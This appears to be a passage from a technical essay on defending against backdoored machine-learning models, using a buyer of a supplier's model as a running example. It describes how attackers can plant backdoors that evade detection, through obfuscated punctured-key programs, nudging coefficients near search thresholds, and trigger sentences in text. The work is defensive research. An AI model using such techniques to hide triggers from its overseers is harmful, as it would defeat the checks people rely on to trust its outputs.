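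### Smoothing over the training data

A buyer can get stronger guarantees by doing the training themselves, if the attacker can only tamper with some of the data. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train thousands of models, each on a small random selection of the data with added noise. The models then vote on a noisy version of the test input. Most selections contain few poisoned examples, so the attacker has little influence on the vote.

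They tested this by having 10,000 models vote on whether a handwritten digit was a 1 or a 7. The attacker could slightly alter 2% of the training images as well as the test image. The vote was provably correct on more than 45% of test images, whatever the attacker did within these limits. An earlier method that adds noise to the full training set could certify nothing once the share of poisoned images exceeded 0.5%. But 45% is a weak result for a choice between two digits, because a program that always answers "1" would be provably correct on about half the images.

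*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the mathematics of differential privacy to combine protections for training and use. One version splits the training data into N parts and trains a model on each. If the attacker changes R examples, at most R of the N models are affected. The method also adds noise to the test input, and privacy accounting gives a single bound for both kinds of tampering. In tests on images of digits and everyday objects, the method certified predictions against joint attacks that no earlier method covered.

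These certificates hold even when an attacker targets one particular input, provided the attacker can change only a limited amount of the training data. But they are no use to a tax office that buys a finished model from Eve, because Eve controls the whole training process.

### Combining local and global queries

Alam and Saalmann list combining smoothing with self-correction as an open question. The main obstacle is that a small neighbourhood contains very little of a high-dimensional domain. An accuracy check that allows 1% of answers to be wrong can protect a neighbourhood only if that neighbourhood contains more than about 1% of the domain. This requires a radius of at least 0.955 in the 100-dimensional unit ball, but only 0.22 in three dimensions. A combined method therefore looks most promising for inputs that vary in only a few independent ways.

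Smoothing and self-correction coincide at the centre of a ball, where averaging a linear rule over opposite points gives the right value. Averaging over points drawn uniformly from the ball is then both smoothing, with noise as wide as the domain, and self-correction.

The linear mitigator also allows a limited combination of the two approaches, because it works on any convex domain. Suppose tax owed follows a different linear rule in each income band. The office could run the mitigator separately in each band, so the labels would need to be linear only within that band. It would also have to check the model's accuracy in each band. If a band held 1% of all filings, the office would need about a million random audits to collect the roughly 10,000 clean samples required for the basic check, unless it could sample from that band directly. A few such divisions may be practical, but splitting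 each of 100 variables in two would create 2¹⁰⁰ regions, far too many to check.

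## When mitigation cannot beat training from scratch

A buyer can always discard the suspect model and train a new one on clean samples. Keeping the suspect model therefore helps only if querying it on chosen inputs is more useful than having correct labels for random inputs. For some tasks the queries are far more useful, but for others they add nothing, even if the model is correct on every input.

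### Treating a sample as the whole population

Learning theorists compared queries with random samples long before anyone connected the question with backdoors. In agnostic learning, the labels may follow no simple rule, and the learner must find a function whose error is within ε of the best in some class, such as all linear classifiers. Kearns and colleagues conjectured in 1994 that queries to the labelling function don't help with agnostic learning. Feldman (2009), in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, proved the conjecture for learners that must work for every distribution of inputs.

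The proof turns any learner that uses queries into one that doesn't. Suppose the tax office has such a learning algorithm and a random sample of audited filings. It runs the algorithm in an imaginary country where these are the only filings:

1. When the algorithm needs a random example, the office picks one of the audited filings at random.
2. When the algorithm queries an audited filing, the office returns the audited label.
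3. When the algorithm queries any other filing, the office returns "not fraud".

The invented answers in step 3 don't affect the error, because the other filings don't occur in the imaginary country. The algorithm must also work for every possible labelling, including one in which all those filings are honest. So if the office sets the accuracy to ε/2, the algorithm finds a function whose error on the audited filings is within ε/2 of the best in the class.

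The office also needs this function to be accurate in the real country. With a large enough sample, the error on the sample is within ε/4 of the real error, simultaneously for every function in the class and every function the algorithm might output. Moving to the real country therefore adds at most ε/4 for the algorithm's output and ε/4 for the best function in the class, which brings the total to at most ε.

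The required sample size is on the order of

(d log(d/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where δ is the failure probability. The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that these functions can label in every possible way. Apart from the logarithmic factor, agnostic learning takes about this many samples anyway. The running time is that of the original algorithm plus the time to process the sample.

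### From learners to mitigators

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the theorem to the case of an honest supplier. A mitigator has to work with every accurate model, including one that labels every input correctly. Given that model, the mitigator is a learner with queries, and Feldman's proof turns it into a learner that is about as fast and needs only random samples. So in general, a mitigator that works for all input distributions can't be faster than learning from scratch.

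This argument has a gap, because a mitigator doesn't have to be an agnostic learner. It may assume that the correct labels closely follow some rule in the class, in which case queries to an honest function can help a great deal. For example, every function in a class could encode its own description in a tiny, fixed part of the domain. Random samples would almost never land there, but a learner with queries could read the description directly.

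A mitigator can't rely on this trick, since Eve could overwrite the corner without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy. In the imaginary country, a model that returns the audited labels where they exist and "not fraud" everywhere else makes no errors. Eve could have supplied that model, so a secure mitigator has to work with it. The proof therefore still holds when the labels exactly follow a rule in the class.

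Feldman's theorem applies to algorithms that output a finished function, so it limits global mitigation. A local mitigator keeps querying the suspect model, but its security guarantee leads to a similar limit for yes-or-no labels. Suppose a local mitigator works for every input distribution, tolerates an error rate of ε₀ and uses no clean samples. The office takes 1/ε₀ audited filings and one new filing, treats them as the whole population, and builds a model that returns the audited filings' labels and a guess for the new filing.

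This model's error rate is below ε₀ even if the guess is wrong, so the mitigator must give the new filing practically the canonical label either way. Canonical labels are right for most of this small population, and the new filing is no more likely than the others to be an exception. The office has therefore labelled a new filing reliably from audited ones, without Eve's help and in about the time the mitigator takes.

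### Why uniform inputs are different

The mitigators for Fourier-heavy functions, linear functions and polynomials are guaranteed to work only on uniformly distributed inputs. They have no guarantee in the imaginary country, so Feldman's proof does not apply to them. A million filings with 100 yes-or-no entries each are a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible filings. Each query of the Fourier search, taken by itself, is uniformly random, so it hits an audited filing with probability below 10⁻²⁴. Practically every query would return "not fraud", and the search would find only a constant function.

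But uniform inputs are not enough on their own. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a ground truth with no structure, where a separate coin toss determines the label of each n-bit string. The label of one string then carries no information about the label of any other. A global mitigator can do no better than to store every label it gets, from clean samples or queries, in a lookup table and guess the rest.

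A learner without queries can fill a table of the same size from clean samples. Its only disadvantage is that random samples sometimes repeat, whereas the mitigator can always query a new input. If the table covers at most half the domain, as the proof assumes, the learner needs on average at most twice as many samples as the mitigator's samples and queries combined. Even for a table covering half the domain, the factor is only about 1.39, because collecting half of all inputs takes about 0.69 × 2ⁿ random draws.

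Neither table would help much, because a table that covers half the domain still leaves a 25% error rate. A secure local mitigator can't do better than guess the label of an input x* that its clean samples miss. Eve can flip the model's answer at x* without affecting its accuracy, so the mitigator's label can't depend on that answer, and the model's other answers don't help determine the label of x*.

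### Parity with noise

Parity functions are the clearest case in which queries help a learner more than random samples do. In the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN), the correct label for a string of n bits is the parity of the bits at a secret set of positions, but noise flips each label with a fixed probability, such as 10%. The learner has to find the set from random strings and their noisy labels.

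Without noise, each sample is a linear equation, and slightly more than n of them are enough to find the set by Gaussian elimination. With 10% noise and n = 1,000, the probability that 1,000 equations contain no errors is about 10⁻⁴⁶. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the standard assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can recover a random secret with constant probability when n is large.

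Queries to an accurate model make the same problem easy. Suppose Eve's model disagrees with at most 20% of the noisy labels. Noise flips 10% of the labels, so the model differs from the true parity on at most 12.5% of inputs. The buyer can test whether the first position belongs to the secret set by querying a random string and the same string with its first bit flipped. The model is right on both with probability at least 75%, and in that case its answers differ exactly when the position belongs to the set.

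The buyer can use the same random strings for all the positions. Querying 150 strings, each once unchanged and once with each bit flipped, takes about 150,000 queries. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that any of the 1,000 positions gets a wrong majority result is below 1 in 100,000. The buyer gets the same parity function from every sufficiently accurate model, so Eve cannot influence it. The buyer needs clean samples only to check the model's accuracy.

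According to Feldman, learning noisy parities is equivalent to decoding random linear codes, a long-standing problem in coding theory. The best algorithm known in 2009 took time on the order of 2^(n/log n), or about 2¹⁰⁰ for n = 1,000. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (September 2026) still cites this 2003 algorithm and describes the result as subexponential.

The AI-generated results of the following two months don't seem to have changed this, and LPN still appears to be hard in late 2026. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but its algorithm is only subexponential, and LPN already had a subexponential algorithm. Anthropic's lattice attack concerns a different problem. LPN resembles Learning With Errors, as *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) explains, but it works modulo 2 with random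 flips.

Feldman also proved that queries help on uniform inputs if one-way functions exist. The hardness of LPN implies this assumption, but the reverse may not be true. The construction splits each input into z and x, and the label is a secret parity of x plus a pseudorandom bit computed from z, modulo 2. Random samples practically never repeat a value of z, so their labels look random. A learner with queries can keep z fixed and vary x, which leaves only the parity, possibly with every label flipped. The full construction uses many such blocks, and the parity in each one encodes the keys needed to predict the earlier ones. A learner can therefore recover most of the function even if some blocks are corrupted.

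### Buyers who can read the code

These limits apply to buyers who can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a buyer with access to the code could do better. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* studies buyers who have the code, using the game described earlier, in which the attacker alters a function at a random input, the trigger. The attacker chooses the original function from a known class before learning the trigger. The altered function must come from the same class and may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a new random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which pair it has.

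If the class contains all circuits of polynomial size, which can express any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function. Cryptographers constructed it in 2021 from well-studied assumptions.

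The original function in the proof is a scrambled program for a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. After learning the trigger, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right output on every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about the output there. The altered program uses this key and has the wrong answer for the trigger written into it.

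The defender can't notice the backdoor because two undetectable changes turn the original program into the backdoored one. The first change replaces the key with a punctured key and writes in the right answer. The program still computes the same function, so obfuscation hides the change. The second replaces the right answer with the wrong one, which is undetectable because the punctured key can't be used to tell which is right. The defender therefore fails even with both the code and the trigger, and the two functions differ at only one input.

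The same construction defeats an efficient mitigator that aims only for canonical labels. If the mitigator is accurate, it usually returns the program's own answer on a random input. It can't distinguish the altered program and the trigger from the original program and a random input, so it usually returns the altered program's wrong answer at the trigger. Given the original program and the same trigger, it usually returns the right answer. A secure mitigator would have to return practically the same label in both cases.

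This result concerns the worst case in a very large class, where the attacker chooses a ground truth that is as unpredictable as possible. Nothing suggests that tax fraud or medical diagnoses behave like a pseudorandom function. But the theorem shows that access to the code can't replace assumptions about the task.

### A defence that takes one evaluation

For decision trees on uniform inputs, the defender can win by running the suspect tree once. The defender counts the tests the tree applies to the input before reaching an answer, and raises an alarm if there are too many.

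Suppose the trigger passes through a tests in the original tree and b tests in the altered one. Every input that matches the trigger on the bits tested along these two paths follows the same paths, so the trees disagree on all of these inputs. They make up at least 2^(−a−b) of the domain, and the attacker may change at most a fraction ε, so at least one of the paths must be long.

For example, suppose each tree has at most 1,000 endpoints and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Then a + b is at least 40. A random input reaches a given endpoint at depth 20 or more with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, so it reaches any of them with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%. If the defender raises an alarm whenever an input goes through 20 or more tests, the false alarm rate is at most 0.1%. The defender misses the trigger only if its path in the original tree was already at least 20 tests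 long, which also happens with probability at most 0.1%.

This method is faster than any learning algorithm could be, and it uses no labelled samples. However, the model must be an actual decision tree that the defender can inspect, and extending the idea to other models may be difficult. Thomas Read found two Boolean formulas that differ at only one input. On random inputs, every gate in the altered formula still receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a defender who looks for unusual activity at single gates would see nothing suspicious at the trigger.

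### Two sets of assumptions

The game and the definition of backdoor removal differ in almost every respect:

| | Backdoor removal | Detection game |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the population | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input to be labelled | The attacker | Chance |
| Correct labels | May be noisy | Exactly follow a function in the class |
| Clean samples | Some methods use them | None |
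| Access to the model | Queries only | Full code |
| Goal | A canonical label | The original function's label |

The trigger in the game must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ at one input and call either the original. The defender has no clean labels, so they could not tell which one was right. Goldwasser and colleagues can let the attacker choose the input because they require only a canonical label.

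The tax office's problem has features of both settings, since Eve chooses her clients but the office may well have the model's code. The decision-tree check gives no guarantee here, because Eve could choose a client whose path in an honest tree is already long. The honest tree would then trigger a false alarm on that client's filing, so an alarm would not show which label was right.

Both settings allow much less corruption when inputs can have any distribution. In the game, a defender with unlimited computing time can win with near certainty only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The argument above for local mitigators leads to a similar limit, because no method can learn a class reliably from far fewer samples than its VC dimension. For parities of 1,000 bits, the VC dimension is 1,000, so the suspect model could be wrong on at most about 0.1% of inputs. On uniform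 inputs, comparing pairs of queries works for any error rate below 25%.

### Are correctable functions easy to learn anyway?

If the labels are structured enough for a mitigator to correct a model, the buyer may be able to learn them from scratch instead. This is often true for linear functions. The basic linear mitigator avoids the need for the roughly n clean samples that regression takes, but this helps only if n is larger than the number of samples needed to check the suspect model's accuracy.

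To be 99% confident that the model misses the tolerance on fewer than 1% of inputs, the buyer needs about 460 clean samples, even if the model passes on all of them. With a few hundred variables and little noise, the buyer could fit the rule from those samples and ignore Eve's model. Mitigation therefore makes sense only when the task has thousands of variables, labels are expensive and the model is extremely precise.

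The objection is weaker for functions of degree log n, because no known method learns them from random samples in polynomial time. But mitigation may not save any time at practical sizes, as the earlier figures for 1,024 variables showed. It saves much more at such sizes for noisy parities, where 150,000 queries replace an infeasible search.

These harder examples also raise the question of how the supplier got an accurate model. If nobody can learn a noisy parity from random samples, Eve can't either. She needs some advantage over the buyer, such as already knowing the rule or being able to run experiments that give labels for inputs she chooses. For linear functions, she may have more data, perhaps pooled from many clients. Mitigation is therefore most useful when the supplier has such an advantage and the buyer can't easily match it.

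An easily learned class can also help a buyer who has no clean labels. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* proves that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable in the game. The defender labels small batches of random inputs with the suspect model itself, learns a new function from each batch, and takes a vote of these functions on the input in question. With about 1/(5ε) inputs per batch, at least four fifths of the batches are expected to contain no altered label. The vote is reliable because the trigger is random. If Eve could choose the input, she could pick one that honestly learned functions tend to get wrong.

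Researchers are still finding natural classes for which queries seem to help. A halfspace assigns points to each entry in a filing and compares the total with a threshold, as many scoring systems do. *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) describes an algorithm for uniform ±1 inputs that queries an arbitrary function and finds a halfspace whose error is within ε of the best halfspace's. It runs in time polynomial in n plus a term that depends only on ε. The best earlier algorithm uses random samples and takes time n raised to a power that grows as ε shrinks.

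Neeman's algorithm is not a secure mitigator as it stands. Any two parities differ on half of all inputs, so a small change to the model can't turn one into another. Two halfspaces, however, can differ on very few inputs. Eve might be able to alter her model slightly to influence which halfspace the algorithm returns, and so clear a client whose score is close to the threshold.

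## Which real tasks have the needed structure

The mitigators require inputs that are uniformly distributed over a known domain and correct labels that lie very close to a linear function, a polynomial or a Fourier-heavy function. They also require a suspect model that is almost always right or, for numerical labels, extremely precise. Tax filings are far from uniformly distributed, because real incomes and deductions cluster. Photographs and text aren't uniformly distributed either.

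Inputs are uniformly distributed mainly when someone has designed them that way. A laboratory can build every combination of a few mutations in a protein and test each one equally often. An engineer training a fast model to approximate a slow simulation can choose the simulation's settings uniformly at random. Even then, the labels at different inputs must be related in a way the mitigator can use.

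### Which functions have random self-reductions

Whether a function has a random self-reduction depends little on how hard it is to compute. The permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs, is at least as hard to compute as any NP-complete problem. But it is a polynomial in the matrix entries, so the corrector that queries points on a random line works for it over a large enough finite field.

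The limit on NP-complete problems mentioned earlier comes from a 1993 theorem by Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow. They proved that no NP-complete problem has a random self-reduction that chooses all its queries in advance, unless the polynomial hierarchy (a tower of ever harder problem classes built on NP) collapses to its third level. The theorem doesn't cover reductions that choose later queries based on earlier answers.

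This limit rules out little in practice, because few classifiers are meant to solve an NP-complete problem in full generality. The usual obstacle is that nobody knows an identity that relates the labels of different inputs.

### Searching for identities automatically

For four decades, experts derived these identities by hand. Erata and colleagues automated the search with a tool called Bitween. The user supplies a program that computes a function f and a set of query rules, usually x + r, x − r, xr, x and r, where r is random. Bitween then works as follows:

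1. Draw random values of x and r, and run the program at all the query points.
2. Form all products of the answers up to a degree of two or three.
3. Use linear regression to express one answer as a weighted sum of these products, and repeatedly drop the products with small weights.
4. Round the remaining weights to simple fractions.
5. Check the resulting equation with a computer algebra system.

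One of its finds concerns the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped function common in neural networks. From 15 random samples, Bitween found that

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

Erata and colleagues believe this is the first known random self-reduction for the sigmoid. For x = 1 and r = 2, it computes σ(1) = 0.731 from σ(3) = 0.9526 and σ(2) = 0.8808.

The tests of Bitween covered 80 functions from science and machine learning, including exponentials, trigonometric functions and neural network activation functions. With linear regression and the fixed query rules, Bitween found a reduction for 43 of them, or 54%. With three other fitting methods, it found reductions for between 32% and 51% of the functions.

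In a second version, a language model proposes new query rules and uses Bitween's tools to fit and check the equations. With Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, this version found reductions for 64 functions, or 80%. Without the tools, the same model found reductions for 64% of the functions and returned 172 equations that failed the check, compared with 26 with the tools. The new query rules helped with f(x) = exp(x²), for which the fixed rules gave no reduction but the language model found that f(x)f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)). This version also found reductions for all 17 functions in a further test on matrices, quaternions and similar objects. A reduction may still exist where the search fails, because Bitween tries only equations of low degree and the query rules it is given.

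These success rates are weak evidence of security. A mitigator needs every query to be uniform over the domain, but Bitween draws x and r from the interval between −10 and 10. For x = 10, half of the queries at x + r fall outside that interval. Some identities also hide too little of the input. For the two-input softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, Bitween found that f(x + r, y + r) = f(x, y). Adding r to both inputs leaves the difference x − y unchanged, so Eve can defeat a mitigator that uses this identity by corrupting only the pairs with one particular difference.

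The sigmoid identity also magnifies errors. For x = 1 and r = 8, lowering the answer at x + r by 0.0001 changes the result from 0.73 to 0.60.

All the benchmark functions also have known formulas, so a buyer could compute them without any model. Bitween's last step relies on the formula. For a task without a known formula, a buyer could look for identities in the suspect model's own answers. If each query is uniformly random and the model is right on most inputs, an identity that holds for the model at random points also holds for the ground truth at nearly as many points. The identity might still fail at the one input the buyer cares about.

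### How sparse protein measurements are

Protein experiments provide some of the most complete data on whether real labels have few large Fourier coefficients. Brookes, Aghazadeh and Listgarten (2022) analysed two of them in *On the sparsity of fitness functions and implications for learning*. One measured the brightness of a blue fluorescent protein for all 8,192 combinations of two possible amino acids at each of 13 positions. The other covered 2,030 of the 2,048 combinations at 11 positions in a yeast protein. If the two choices at each position are written as +1 and −1, the labels have the same Fourier expansion that the global mitigator uses.

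The 25 largest coefficients explained over 95% of the variance for the fluorescent protein and over 80% for the yeast protein. None of the coefficients was exactly zero, but measurement noise alone would make them all slightly non-zero.

The τ-heavy condition allows some noise, but much less than these data contain. Suppose a τ-heavy function with k terms fits the labels. Each squared coefficient is at least τ², and their sum is at most roughly the variance of the labels, so τ² is at most about 1/k of the variance. The theorem allows a squared error of (τ/6)², so everything outside the k terms can make up at most about 1/(36k) of the variance.

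| Protein | Terms kept | Variance left unexplained | Limit, 1/(36k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue fluorescent | 56 | 2.9% | 0.05% |
| Yeast | 76 | 9.6% | 0.04% |

Labels can thus be sparse enough to learn efficiently but not nearly heavy enough for the security proof. Brookes and colleagues recovered 95% and 87% of the variance in the two datasets from roughly 600 random measurements each.

Because no gap separates the large coefficients from the small ones, Eve can influence which ones the search returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of the true coefficients are close to 0.05, the search threshold. Eve can change each one slightly to put it above or below the threshold. If 20 of the corresponding terms are positive at her chosen input, removing them lowers the output there by about 1, half the range of the labels, but adds only about 0.05 to the average squared error.

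### Simple rules behind a sigmoid

Low degree looks more promising. In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) reanalysed 20 protein datasets and found that the effects of single positions and pairs explained a median of 96% of the variance, and at least 92% in every dataset. In all but one dataset, 6 to 44 terms were enough to explain 90% of the variance. The exception was the dataset for the protein GB1, in which the experimenters had chosen positions because they interact.

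These figures depend on a correction for the experiments' limited measurement range. Park and colleagues assume that the terms add up to a hidden score, and that the measured value is a sigmoid of this score, flattening at the lowest and highest values the experiment can detect. Without the sigmoid, single positions and pairs explained a median of 87% of the variance. In one antibody dataset, single positions explained 97% with the sigmoid and 1% without it.

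The hidden score, not the label, is therefore the simple function. A buyer could convert the model's answers back into scores before applying a mitigator, but near the limits of measurement, a tiny error in the answer becomes a large error in the score.

An accuracy check can also be uninformative on the antibody dataset, because 99.9% of its 65,536 variants showed no measurable binding to their target. A model that always predicts "no binding" is right on 99.9% of uniformly random inputs, so Eve could reach that accuracy while giving false answers for all of the roughly 66 variants that a drug developer would want to find.

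The same data suggest that an outside supplier could be useful. Ten effects accounted for 90% of the variance in the antibody dataset, but identifying them took more than 16,000 random measurements. Another dataset of the same size, in which few variants were at the limits, needed only 99. Excluding three small datasets, the median number of measurements needed was 5% of all possible variants, which is too many to measure for long sequences. A supplier who could choose informative variants to measure might build a much better model than the buyer could from random ones.

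But longer sequences would also make the heavy condition stricter. Park and colleagues extrapolate that a protein with two choices at each of 100 positions would need about 10,000 of its roughly 10³⁰ terms for 90% accuracy. With that many terms, the theorem would allow only about one part in 360,000 of the variance to remain unexplained, while 90% accuracy leaves a tenth unexplained.

### The spectrum of a model

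Researchers have used similar Fourier methods to explain the outputs of language models. They divide a prompt into parts, such as words, and assign each part +1 or −1 depending on whether it is kept or masked. The model's output is then a function of these values, and a few large Fourier coefficients show which combinations of words matter.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) credits an earlier method, SPEX, as the first robust way to compute interactions among about 1,000 parts. A previous framework stopped at about 20. *ProxySPEX* also cites work showing that transformers, the networks behind most language models, have sparse spectra. But the standard sparse transform behind SPEX failed on every problem studied in *SPEX* (2025) until the researchers modified it, so real outputs may be less tidy than the theory of such transforms assumes.

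Even a perfectly sparse spectrum of this kind wouldn't be enough for the mitigation theorem to apply. All the maskings come from a single prompt, so Eve could corrupt every one of them without affecting the model's accuracy on other prompts. Randomized smoothing has the same weakness. Many half-masked prompts also have no correct label to compare with.

These spectra also describe the model, while the theorem concerns the ground truth, whose spectrum can differ. *On Recovering Higher-order Interactions from Protein Language Models* (2024) examined ESM2, a language model for protein sequences, and found that interactions among many positions dominated large parts of its spectrum. Park and colleagues found mostly effects of single positions and pairs in laboratory measurements. The methods differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to infer one spectrum from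 the other.

A supplier can deliberately make a model's spectrum sparse. *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks* describes a training method that penalises networks for having many non-zero spectral coefficients. If a model trained this way has a sparse spectrum, the penalty may be more responsible for that than the task.

A buyer therefore needs evidence from real labels and a way to measure interactions that doesn't produce false ones. Park and colleagues blame many earlier reports of complex interactions on methods that compare every variant with one reference protein, which lets measurement noise accumulate. To avoid such mistakes, *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a study of what protein models learn, first tests its measurements on artificial data whose interactions are known exactly, then applies them to laboratory data for GB1.

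### Testing the assumption cheaply

For linear rules, the 2018 test that Goldwasser and colleagues cite comes from Weihao Kong and Gregory Valiant. It estimates how well the best linear rule fits the labels without finding the rule. Suppose that the n input variables are uncorrelated, and that each of them, like the label, has mean 0 and variance 1. The buyer takes two clean samples, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and computes

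y₁y₂(x₁ · x₂),

where x₁ · x₂ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The average of this quantity is the share of the variance that the best linear rule explains. This is because the average of y times x is the list of the best rule's weights, and since the two samples are independent, the average of the whole expression is the sum of the squared weights.

A single pair gives a very noisy estimate, with a spread of about √n. But m samples form about m²/2 pairs, which reduces the error to about √(2n)/m. For a million variables, 20,000 samples are enough to estimate the explained share to within about 7 percentage points, whereas fitting the rule would take about a million.

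This can quickly show that a task is far from linear, but it can't confirm that a task is linear enough. In the earlier example with 100 variables, the correct labels had to be within 5 cents of the rule on 99% of filings. If tax bills have a standard deviation of $1,000, the square of a 5-cent error is only 2.5 billionths of the variance.

If the inputs are uniform, the Fourier method allows a better check after the buyer has run the mitigator. The buyer examines the function g that the mitigator returns. If every coefficient of g is at least τ in absolute value and its squared loss on fresh clean samples is clearly below (τ/6)², then g is a τ-heavy function close enough to the labels. The theorem requires only that such a function exists, so the buyer no longer has to assume it. Labels like the protein measurements would fail this check.

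It is much harder to test whether the inputs are uniform. Suppose each input has 100 bits, and the population consists of a billion randomly chosen inputs. A buyer with 1,000 samples will almost certainly see no repeats, and without repeats the samples look exactly like uniform ones. Eve's model could be correct on the billion real inputs and arbitrary on all the others, and almost all of the Fourier search's queries would be among those others.

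In 2023, Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan proposed testable learning to address a similar problem in ordinary learning. It pairs a learning algorithm with a test of the samples that passes if the inputs follow the assumed distribution. Whenever the test passes, the learned function is nearly as accurate as the best one in its class, even if the inputs differ from the assumption in ways the test doesn't detect. The test therefore needs to check only the properties of the distribution that the accuracy proof uses, such as the averages of products of a few input coordinates.

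Goldwasser and colleagues mention testable learning when they express the hope that, for some mitigators, an accurate output could prove that the population is suitable. But testable learning guarantees only accuracy, which Eve's model already has. A version for backdoors would also have to guarantee that Eve had no influence on the output. Checking the averages of products of a few inputs would not be enough, because her model can be far more complicated than the functions those averages constrain.

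### Wider families, network weights and language

Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence and propose two ways to make them more practical. The first is to find broader families of labels that are common in real data and have suitable random self-reductions. The protein results suggest one candidate, low-degree functions passed through a sigmoid, but a mitigator for them would have to handle labels at the limits of measurement.

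The second is to use knowledge of how the model is built. A mitigator could assume that the suspect model is a neural network of a certain design, or it could read the weights. In the proofs that errors must grow with the number of variables, Eve can supply any function, so restricting her to a particular kind of network might weaken those limits. She could still do harm, since some of the undetectable backdoors of 2022 are in networks with a single hidden layer. The result on obfuscated programs also limits what reading the weights can achieve in the worst case.

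The 2024 paper on these mitigators is entirely theoretical. Researchers have run the Fourier search on a trained network that encodes messages, but they did so to understand the network rather than to clean it. In an April 2026 lecture, Vafa still listed as an open question how well such sanitization works in practice, according to the notes by Alam and Saalmann.

Another question from the lecture is whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful sense. That would require a rule for computing a text's label from the labels of other texts, each of which, on its own, looks like a random draw from ordinary writing. Erata and colleagues note that their framework, which assumes uniform inputs, could be adapted to other distributions in this way, but leave that for later work.

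Paraphrasing doesn't meet this requirement because the paraphrases of an email all share its meaning, so Eve could train her model to mislabel every one. Splitting a document into sentences and placing each one in a different random document also fails, because each query would still contain an original sentence, which Eve could use as a trigger. The corrector for modular addition had the same flaw. For strings of bits, adding a random string hides the original completely, but nobody knows of an operation on sentences that does this and still allows the label to be recovered.

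Narrow tasks may come closer to having the needed structure. If a question asks for the total of two prices, the buyer can use the self-reduction for addition to replace the prices with random ones and recover the right total from several answers. This protects against a backdoor triggered by the prices, but not one triggered by the wording of the question.
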